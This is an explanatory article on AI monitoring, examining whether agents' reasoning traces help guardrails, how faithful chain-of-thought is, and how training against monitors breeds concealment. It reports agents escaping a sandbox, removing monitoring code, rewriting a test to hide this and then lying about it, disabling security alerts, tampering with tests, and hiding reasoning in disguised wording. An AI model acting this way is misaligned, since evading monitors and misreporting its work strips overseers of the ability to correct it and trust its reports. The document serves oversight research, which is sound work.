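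Random variation between runs can also look like an effect in these tests if a hint barely changes the model's answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter to make the estimates less sensitive to such cases when they released part of their test suite in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

The criticism does not affect the outcome-property results, because there the researchers label the behaviour itself without inferring its cause. It matters for a guardrail that must identify why an agent is acting, for example whether an instruction planted in a web page led it to send out a file. Even with perfect causal recall, the monitor would only recognise the planted instruction's influence, and the guardrail would still have to estimate whether sending the file causes harm.

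### From 19% to 51% missed

Reading the reasoning made detection worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). The institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation that involved no real systems. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it received only the log of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

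According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 does not give the number of records in the comparison or a reason for the decline. If there were only 40 violations, the margin of error on the 32-point increase would be about 20 points either way, assuming the records were independent. The increase would probably still be real, but it could be as small as 12 points. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the records came from near-identical runs.

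Exame also gives no false alarm rate. The monitor may have become worse at telling violations from harmless actions, or it may have become more reluctant to flag anything. These possibilities have different consequences for a guardrail. Suppose that 2% of actions are violations and that the monitor raised false alarms on 10% of harmless actions when it saw only the log. The last two rows show what might have happened when it also saw the reasoning:

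| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Probability of a violation if flagged | Probability of a violation if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log only | 19% | 10% | 14% | 0.4% |
| With reasoning, same false alarm rate | 51% | 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| With reasoning, far fewer false alarms | 51% | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |

If false alarms had fallen to 1%, a flag would have become much stronger evidence of a violation. But either way, an action the monitor let through would be more than twice as likely to be a violation as before. A guardrail that kept using the error rates from the action-only test would greatly underestimate the risk of such actions.

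An ideal Bayesian reader would not do worse on average with more evidence, so the monitor was probably misusing the reasoning. An agent that breaks a rule often writes why it thinks the rule doesn't apply, and the monitor may accept that argument. A long trace might also distract the monitor from the one line in the log that matters. The published result doesn't directly support either explanation.

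The institute also points to the risk of correlated failures, in which two systems tend to go wrong in the same cases. The agent and the monitor belonged to the same model family and may share blind spots. If the agent, GPT-6 Astra, misreads an instruction as permission, the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may accept the same misreading when it appears in the agent's reasoning. The monitor would then miss a larger share of this agent's violations than its miss rate on other agents' violations suggests.

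A monitor from the same model family as the agent may therefore understand its reasoning better but also share its mistakes. Guan and colleagues worried that OpenAI monitors might understand OpenAI agents unusually well, which would inflate the scores. Testing monitors from several developers on the same traces would help separate these effects, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

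One simulation is too little evidence to conclude that a guardrail should ignore the reasoning. In his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a review of the GPT-6.2 system card that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A study presented at NeurIPS in 2025 found that reasoning helped monitors detect subtle sabotage but misled them in more obvious cases.

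The trace can add a lot when a malicious change looks like ordinary code, because the log then contains little evidence. If the agent has plainly copied a password file to an outside server, the log is nearly conclusive on its own, so the trace adds little, and an excuse in it can still mislead the guardrail.

Misleading text can also reach a monitor that never sees the reasoning. In their own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which an agent's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed to be aimed at the model grading the agent's work.

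### Do monitors check the argument or the conclusion?

A monitor that can be persuaded to abandon a correct verdict may not be checking the reasoning very closely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult physics questions. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each, and the lead author settled disagreements. In total, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

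The 24 solutions are especially relevant to oversight because their conclusions look correct. Eight monitors judged whether each solution contained an error, both with and without an answer labeled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

Seeing the correct answer raised the monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate) from 0.637 to 0.796, where guessing would give 0.5. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by about 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, recall fell by about eight points, with a confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a three-point rise. Seeing the correct answer helped the monitors notice wrong answers, but there was no sign that it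 helped them check the steps.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same but told seven of the monitors that a wrong answer was correct. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in an intermediate step, although the reviewers had found no error there.

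The 24 faulty solutions are a small sample, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Finding a false step in advanced physics is also harder than noticing a sentence like "Let's hack". But an agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't write a sentence like that, so the guardrail has to check whether the agent's argument holds to catch the mistake.

A guardrail normally has no trusted answer before an action takes place, so the 0.637 is the more relevant figure. But if its input presents "all safety checks passed" as an established fact, the guardrail might treat that claim as a trusted answer and stop checking the deletion plan for flaws, such as a backup stored on the volume that the agent is about to delete.

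### Evidence from real incidents

Researchers design most monitoring tests around misbehaviour they already know about. Real incidents are less predictable, and they show how monitoring works alongside other defences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the incident through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

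The replay suggests that the record contained enough evidence for someone to intervene in time, but it doesn't show how much of that evidence was in the reasoning. The new system first looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and further agents can investigate the full transcript to work out what happened and decide whether a human should step in. OpenAI also built the system after the incident, so it knew what kind of attack to prepare for. To learn what the reasoning contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the replay with the reasoning removed.

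A September incident was a fairer test because the monitoring was live. During training, a model exploited a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Neither the replay nor the live case gives a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar incidents the system missed.

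Two cases from October show more directly what reasoning can add to an agent's own report. *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes one in which an OpenAI developer asked GPT-6 Astra to add a procedure from a reference program to existing code. The reference program had no monitoring, so Astra removed the monitoring from the developer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. Astra reported the job as finished without mentioning either change, and when the developer asked whether it had removed the monitoring, it said no.

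According to OpenAI, however, Astra had thought about protecting the monitoring but decided that the task gave it permission to remove it, even though another agent had told it not to switch the monitor off even temporarily. Someone who read only the report would not have known that the monitoring was gone. The code changes could have revealed the removal, and the reversed test would have looked very suspicious, but a reader might have put it down to careless copying. The agent's deliberation showed that it had noticed the issue.

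The reasoning also contained an argument that the removal was allowed. A good reader would compare this argument with the other agent's instruction and raise the harm estimate, which could improve detection. A monitor that tends to accept an agent's reading of its task might lower the estimate instead, which could make detection worse.

The other case involved GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher asked it to build evaluation tasks from employees' reactions on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to send anything. Eighty-two messages later, while repairing the software, Sol applied that ban to a monitor's automatic alerts to the security team. It had the recipient list emptied and the notifications turned off, so the monitor kept running and storing its results but no longer alerted anyone. A second agent, which Sol had asked to do the repair, at first called this dangerous and advised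 against it, but Sol later overruled the objection.

According to SMARTmania, OpenAI placed neither case in its most serious category, and no automatic safeguard ended either session. OpenAI has since set a reviewing tool to block attempts to disable monitoring, but does not yet know why the agents behaved this way. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* quotes OpenAI as saying it is developing tests for whether models are inclined to evade monitoring and use "motivated reasoning in order to do so".

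Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar gap between agents' reasoning and their reports. After an agent finished a task, they asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let it reason before it answered. Monitors improved when they could read this new reasoning, especially if the agent had reasoned only briefly during the task. They improved less when they received only the answers. The researchers concluded that the models were not forthcoming with users but revealed more while thinking about the question. They tried only a few questions and regard the results as preliminary.

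Before allowing a deletion, a guardrail could ask the agent whether it has checked the backup. If the agent says yes, its reasoning may show whether it did check or only assumed the backup was there. But an agent that knows why the guardrail is asking might choose its words more carefully.

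## What does the reasoning leave out when nobody has trained the agent to hide anything?

An agent's reasoning can mislead a guardrail even if the agent isn't choosing its words for an audience. Suppose the agent in the server example proposes to delete the customer directory because of an instruction in a stray configuration file comment, but its trace discusses only disk space. The trace omits a factor that mattered. If the agent picked the directory for its size but falsely writes that the records are past their retention date, it has fabricated a justification. An agent may also reason in good faith but look up the backup status of the wrong directory and conclude, correctly but by luck, that a backup exists. Its trace then reaches a true conclusion through an invalid step.

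When the reasoning omits something, the guardrail's harm estimate stays roughly what it would be from the action alone, but a fabrication can push the estimate in the wrong direction. An invalid step makes a correct conclusion look better supported than it is, so the guardrail may trust the agent's next conclusion too much.

Faithfulness is the extent to which the written reasoning reflects the factors that produced the answer or action. Researchers can't simply read those factors from a large network, so they change something, such as the question or the written reasoning, and observe whether and how the rest changes.

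### Anthropic's hint experiment

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, the team gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave separate copies of the models the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some of the six types of hint looked innocent, such as a user's tentative opinion, or worked examples in which a symbol marked the desired option. Others looked illicit, such as a message with the answer and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

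The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the hint to see whether the hint had influenced them. When a model gave the hinted answer, they used another model to check whether the trace referred to the hint. Among the cases where the model appeared to have relied on the hint, the trace mentioned it in 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

These averages combine hints with very different mention rates. For the potentially harmful hints, the rates were 20% for Claude and 29% for R1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. For the unauthorised-access message, TechSpot reports 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude therefore mentioned that message more often than it mentioned hints in general, while R1 mentioned it less often. A guardrail's designers cannot apply the mention rate for one kind of influence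 to another.

Claude's traces were also longer when they left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes this as a sign that the model put effort into misleading justifications. But it also reports that the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and harder questions may need longer traces anyway.

The researchers adjusted the mention rates to account for models switching to the hinted answer by chance. However, the hints were so easy to use that a model could copy the answer without any written reasoning. This makes the experiment more like an agent deleting a directory than an agent planning a long attack.

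Newer models still follow simple hints without mentioning them in their reasoning, some far more often than others. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on 60 questions. They measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without the hint. The difference ranged from three percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When a model had to do a calculation to decode the hint, the difference was at most five points. This fits the argument that models write out what they cannot do internally, but Dhoot and Hao note that some models may have ignored the harder hints.

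Models disclose much less in their final answers than in their traces. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search across 12 models found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search can also count a trace in which the model mentions the hint and dismisses it, so the 87.5% does not mean that models have become more than three times as open as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between trace and answer is more informative because both figures come from the same models and method.

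### False justifications

In a second experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models disclosed that they were exploiting the reward in fewer than 2% of cases, according to The Decoder. Exame reports that they often made up false arguments for their answers instead of mentioning the shortcut.

The models were rewarded for their choice of answer, so a model could have written "the hint points to B, so I'll choose B" and still received the reward. The models may have left out the hint because earlier training had taught them to write arguments that lead up to an answer. Once the reward has fixed the answer, a model with this habit will write an argument for it.

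A guardrail could meet the same pattern. An agent that learned in training to pass a disk-space test by deleting the largest directory might write a persuasive case that the directory is obsolete, even though nobody taught it to deceive. Reading that case might lead a guardrail to lower its estimate of harm, whereas it would have remained uncertain if the trace gave no reason for the deletion.

When asked to explain itself, the agent may also leave out what influenced its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models. The snippets reliably changed the models' answers. When the researchers asked why the answers had changed, the models failed to disclose the influence of the most extreme snippets more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated, harmless-looking reasons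 instead.

Hao and colleagues also found strong internal activity along directions associated with sycophancy and deception while the models gave these explanations, which they take as a sign that the fabrications are systematic. But the models had not produced the snippets themselves, so the result may overstate how often a model misreports its own reasoning.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

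Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes in many parts at once, but a trace is a single sequence of words, so it must leave things out. It can omit the hint and still accurately reflect other parts of the computation.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces behind a hinted answer failed to mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to the traces that had failed:

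| Test | What the researchers do | The trace counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Hint mention | Plant a hint that changes the answer | The model mentions the hint |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with three dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget one written step | The answer it gives without a trace changes |

On the filler test, more than 20% of the failed traces counted as faithful in many settings, and the highest share in any setting was 60%. On the unlearning test, at least half counted as faithful for one of the models, on every task and with every hint, but this test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Results for two larger models were also mixed, with up to 72% passing the filler test for one type of hint and almost none for another.

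Guardrail designers should be careful with the word "faithful" here, because the filler test shows only that the model's answer depended on the text, not that the text gives the true reason. A model that reaches answer B through a fabricated argument would pass, because it would answer something else without the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written steps. Their method, causal mediation analysis, mixes questions and traces from different runs and records the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers:

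| Question shown to the model | Trace shown to the model | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint present | 30% |

The second row differs from the first only in the question, so the hint has a direct effect of 15 percentage points. The third row differs from the first only in the trace, so the hint has an indirect effect of 20 points through the text. The analysis used traces that never mentioned the hint, so any indirect effect means the hint shaped the steps without appearing in them.

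When the hint was attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. When the hint was an answer placed in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that plainly revealing the answer encourages the model to rationalise it afterwards. In one larger model, the traces written with the metadata hint present made the hinted answer less likely.

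*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how such an influence could work. Hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes as it reasons, and the resulting text still sounds plausible to someone looking for holes in the logic. In the server example, the stray comment in the configuration file might lead the agent to give slightly more weight to the directory's age and slightly less to its contents, until deletion seems sensible. The trace would then be part of what caused the deletion, but it would not reveal the comment to the guardrail. According to the paper, such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but would not be enough for complex scheming.

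Zaman and Srivastava's evidence is weaker on whether models would mention the hint if they had more room. They drew 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two small models. Extra traces made little difference for the other types of hint. But whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint, drawing more traces raises the chance of at least one mention. If each trace had a 13% chance of a mention, 16 traces would contain at least one about 89% of the time.

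A guardrail normally gets one trace, the one that led to the proposed action. It could ask the agent to reason again from the start several times, which would take more compute. These results suggest that doing so might reveal the influence of an expert's opinion but would do little to reveal subtler influences.

The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint also performed poorly, with a recall of 31%. To check whether this had distorted the results, Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces that contained no hint words, and their findings held. They conclude that a missing mention doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, but they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

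These tests also don't cover every way a trace can fail. A model could hide information in its choice or order of words, and researchers can look for this by rewording the trace and checking whether the model's performance drops. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) conclude that no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness, and they propose that developers report results from a set of tests. None of the three leading American developers does this yet.

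### Detecting an influence the agent does not admit

A reader may be able to infer an unmentioned influence from the rest of the trace. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model has a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and later wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, but the model wrote down every step from the clue to the answer.

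METR, which tests AI models, was not sure that Anthropic's adjustment always accounted for guessing, so it repeated the experiment in a way that made guessing much harder. It chose maths problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have hidden both its working and its use of the clue.

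METR then built a detector that was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. It still detected about 99% of those runs when the clue was simple enough for the model to use without writing anything, even though models often didn't mention those clues.

This is encouraging, but the detector had an easier task than a guardrail does. METR had written the detector's instructions specifically to distinguish models that used a clue from models that solved the problem. When a model gives a correct answer to a problem it cannot solve, its working also tends to have a visible gap, which a deletion does not leave. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often. However, trying to prompt the models to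 hide their reasoning changed the results little.

Conversely, an agent can admit an influence and escape detection. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that openly relied on a misleading hint in a question's metadata, which the monitor judged reasonable. In another case, a model hid its reliance on a hint behind a plausible justification, and the monitor flagged it anyway. Across six models, the monitor's more common error was flagging models that had resisted the hint. Training an agent to mention more of its influences would therefore not necessarily improve harm estimates.

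### Correct answers from invalid steps

In the school maths study by Puduppully and colleagues (September 2026), the models had no incentive to hide anything, but the main model's traces became less reliable as the problems got harder.

The researchers could detect this because they generated each problem with a program, so they knew which quantities every step should use. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, also 21. To find the number of organs per manatee, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees instead, it gets the same total, because both numbers are 21. The arithmetic and the final answer would be correct, but the step would make no sense because it adds manatees to organs.

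A program checked that the trace used only quantities it had already defined, that each step drew on the right ones, that the arithmetic was correct, and that the trace ended with the quantity in question. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and to the 31.6% mentioned earlier at 23. None of these invalid traces failed because of an arithmetic error, so a monitor that only rechecked the arithmetic would have caught none of them.

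The models trained on traces swapped in from unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. The traces apparently didn't help, since a model trained to answer without one got 88%. Beyond the training range, the models trained on swapped traces got only 16% to 20%, barely better than the 15% from always answering zero. So on familiar problems, a model can write fluent reasoning unrelated to the problem and still usually answer correctly.

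Even relevant steps may come from habit. The researchers took problems the main model could solve and changed only the final question, so that some of the usual steps became unnecessary. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of these steps were needed for the original question. By analogy, an agent that writes "check the backup" before every deletion may be repeating a pattern from training, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that it is thinking about the risk.

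Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid written step doesn't reveal what the network computed internally. But developers often test agents by their results. If an agent moves from routine clean-ups to unfamiliar ones, its traces could become much less sound while its success rate falls more slowly, and the results would not show which traces to distrust.

### How much silence should change the estimate

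The mention rates give a rough idea of how much a guardrail can learn from a trace that contains no sign of a bad influence. Suppose the guardrail starts with a 50% probability that a planted instruction led the agent to propose the deletion. Suppose also that the agent mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. A trace that doesn't mention the influence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the probability only to 43%. At R1's mention rate of 39%, the probability would fall to 38%.

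The harm estimate changes even less. If the deletion has a 40% chance of causing harm when the planted instruction caused it and 2% otherwise, the guardrail's initial estimate is 21%. With the 25% mention rate, a trace that doesn't mention the instruction lowers this to about 18%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold should still block the deletion.

When a task forces the agent to show its working, reasoning that doesn't mention a clue can be much stronger evidence that the agent didn't use it. With METR's error rates, a trace that the detector did not flag would reduce a 50% chance of clue use to below 1%. The guardrail therefore has to judge whether the task forces the agent to show its working. Deleting a directory is closer to copying a hinted answer than to solving a hard maths problem, so the higher figure is the safer guide.

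The trace may be better evidence of what the agent will do next than of why. Hao and colleagues changed models' answers by inserting snippets into their traces, so text in a trace can affect what a model does even if the model's later explanation is false. If the agent writes that it will delete the backup volume after the customer directory, the guardrail should raise its estimate of harm, whatever reason the agent gives.

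## What happens when training penalises reasoning that looks harmful?

Models leave out of their reasoning some of what influenced them, even when they gain nothing by it, and training can reward the omission. If a developer lowers an agent's reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the agent can recover the reward by behaving better, or by misbehaving as before without writing about it. The reasoning looks harmless in both cases, but the agent is safer only if its behaviour has improved.

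### Two ways to earn the reward

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in runs that scored well. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent one point if its code passes the tests, and takes off half a point if a monitor that reads only the trace flags it for cheating. The agent passes 60% of the tasks when it works honestly and 95% when it tampers with the tests. The monitor flags 90% of the tampering that the agent writes about openly, 5% of the tampering that it doesn't mention, and no honest work. (All of these numbers are invented.)

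Without the penalty, tampering earns 0.95 points on average and honest work earns 0.60. With the penalty, open tampering earns only 0.50, so the agent does better if it changes something. It has two alternatives:

*Stop tampering: 0.60 − (0.5 × 0) = 0.60*

*Tamper without mentioning it: 0.95 − (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.925*

If the monitor never flags honest work, silent tampering earns more reward than honest work whenever its expected penalty (here 0.025) is smaller than what it adds to the task score (here 0.35).

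A much heavier penalty could make honest work earn more than silent tampering. At ten points per flag, silent tampering would earn 0.45 and honest work would still earn 0.60. But real monitors raise false alarms. If this one flagged 2% of honest runs, honest work would earn 0.40, which is again less than silent tampering.

An agent can learn to leave tampering out of its reasoning without planning to. Its reasoning varies from run to run, and in some runs it tampers but writes little about it. Those runs are penalised less, so training makes them more common.

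Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument suggests some protection here. If the agent has to write out its plan to tamper successfully, leaving the plan out will lower its task score. For example, if its success rate fell from 95% to 50% without the written plan, silent tampering would score 0.475, less than honest work. This protection weakens as models such as Astra learn to do more without writing.

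### OpenAI's two training runs

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's account of a study by Baker and colleagues, compares two training runs on coding tasks. In each task, the agent had to make a partly finished program pass all its tests. In the baseline run, the reward did not depend on the agent's chain of thought. In the other run, the agent got a lower reward whenever a monitor flagged its chain of thought.

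With the penalty, the agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than the baseline agent. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. It had caught a lot of the baseline agent's cheating, because that agent tended to say what it was going to do.

OpenAI shows one trace from each run. The baseline agent wrote that it would skip all the tests, then added code that skipped them. The penalised agent wrote at length about what might be causing the bug, as a conscientious programmer would, then removed the failing check so that the test passed whatever the program did.

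For a guardrail, the change in what a clean trace means matters more than the change in the amount of cheating. Here is a hypothetical version of the result, with 100 runs of each agent and no false alarms:

| | Baseline agent | Penalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 40 | 25 |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 36 | 1 |
| Cheating that the monitor misses | 4 | 24 |
| Probability of cheating if the monitor flags nothing | 6% | 24% |

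The penalised agent cheats less, but the runs that the monitor doesn't flag are about four times as likely to contain cheating as the unpenalised agent's unflagged runs. A developer who watched only the number of flags would see it fall from 36 to one and might conclude that the cheating had almost stopped.

OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong training pressure to the reasoning traces of their most advanced models. Since unrestricted traces may contain text a company can't show customers, it suggested a separate model could summarise or clean them up for display. A guardrail should still receive the original trace.

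### What the experiment leaves open

The penalised agent got away with crude cheating partly because the monitor saw its trace but not its actions. OpenAI chose this setup to study the effect of supervising the reasoning on its own, and notes that the agent could not have hacked the tests in this way otherwise. Almost anyone who looked at the edited test would have seen the problem. A guardrail always sees the proposed action, so it would probably have caught many of these cases. The result is more worrying for actions that look innocent on their own.

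OpenAI found that light pressure can produce models that are both more capable and better aligned, and the experiment does not show that light pressure always leads to concealment. OpenAI's objection is practical. Developers will find it hard to tell when a model has started to hide its intentions, because they would check by reading the chain of thought, which the training has affected. Nobody has published a threshold below which such pressure is safe, and it probably depends on the task, the model and the amount of training.

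Until recently, the result also came from inside one company. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same kind of obfuscation in openly available models. The models were trained in two environments that gave them an incentive to misbehave, with a reward that combined the task score and the monitor's verdict. In one environment, they misbehaved on simple programming problems that they could have solved honestly.

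All this evidence concerns cheating on tests. An agent that causes harm by mistake has no harmful intent to hide, but a penalty could still change its chain of thought. If training penalises sentences like "I haven't checked whether there is a backup", the agent may learn to stop writing them without learning to check.

### Pressure from other parts of training

Supervising an agent's final output can change what it writes in its trace, even if no grader sees the trace. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising models for a property of their output also removed that property from their reasoning, even when it was relevant to completing the task. For example, a model penalised for admitting in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its trace.

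Penalising harmful-looking answers could also make the reasoning trace look innocent, for two plausible reasons. The model may generalise from "don't write this in the answer" to "don't write this anywhere". A trace also affects the answer that follows it, so an innocent-looking trace makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. When the answer earns a reward, training reinforces the trace along with it.

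This spillover is hard to avoid, because every commercial developer trains its models to give acceptable answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he attributes this largely to Anthropic's training. He suspects the models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning field and the output, and sometimes reason in the output, where graders see it. This is an outsider's judgement, not a measurement.

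Training can also penalise particular words. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) penalised models for using certain terms in their traces, such as "heads" and "tails" in a coin-flip task. The models learned to express the same reasoning in a form that escaped the penalty, and they still relied on this text to do the task. In a task about what different characters know, the models also disguised names that had never appeared in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of substitutions. After this kind of training, a guardrail that looks for suspicious words would no longer find them, although the model would still be doing the same reasoning.

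Models can also learn about a monitor from training documents that describe it. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, invented texts that teach a model something as if it were fact. The first set taught the models to hide known product defects from customers. The researchers then trained one version of each model on more documents about this behaviour, and the other on documents that described a monitor of its reasoning, including the signs the monitor looks for.

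In the test, the model played a customer-support agent at a fictional company. Its instructions contained internal engineering data, and a customer asked whether the company knew of a defect. Haskins and colleagues tested eight models. For gpt-oss-120b, they found that the rate of deception undetected by the monitor was 1.7% in one version of the model and 25.7% in the version that had read about the monitor. The effect was weaker in a harder task that involved stealing login details, where the models needed more of their reasoning to do the task.

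*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduced the customer-support experiment with the same documents and model. The monitor's accuracy was 75.4%, but it caught only 39.5% of the deceptive runs. Even if it never raised a false alarm, an unflagged trace would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which would lower a 20% estimate only to about 13%.

These models had already learned to deceive customers before they read about the monitor, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that hadn't learned to deceive would start to conceal things. It does suggest that a model with something to conceal can start concealing it just from learning about the monitor. Models learn from large amounts of internet text, including public descriptions of how developers monitor them.

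A routine training technique may also make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its actions. Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward if its writing drifts too far from that of an earlier version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use them, but the models learned to do so anyway. The reasoning matched the model's actions in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the earlier model's innocent text while the reward changed the actions. This is a comparison of only two runs, and the researchers present it as a preliminary finding.

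### When developers graded the traces by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to train against their models' reasoning, and both have done it by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model that, in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

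Exposing a trace to the reward code doesn't necessarily change the reward, because code that only runs tests would ignore it. But in some cases the code that received the trace included preference models, which score how good a response looks. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but that it may plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

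In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is partly reassuring, because it means the model wasn't relying on private meanings in the exact wording, at least in maths. But the test can't show whether the model had learned to leave things out, since a paraphrase of incomplete reasoning is also incomplete.

Anthropic also describes how such pressure can reach a model indirectly. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer can therefore stop grading reasoning traces and still pass on habits that the grading produced in earlier models.

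According to Redwood Research, the 8% error was at least Anthropic's second of this kind. An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. METR helped clear up that case.

Redwood Research argues that the larger error would have been easy to find. Checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would have had an above 99.9% chance of revealing at least one exposed trace, but at most a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error. To find the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

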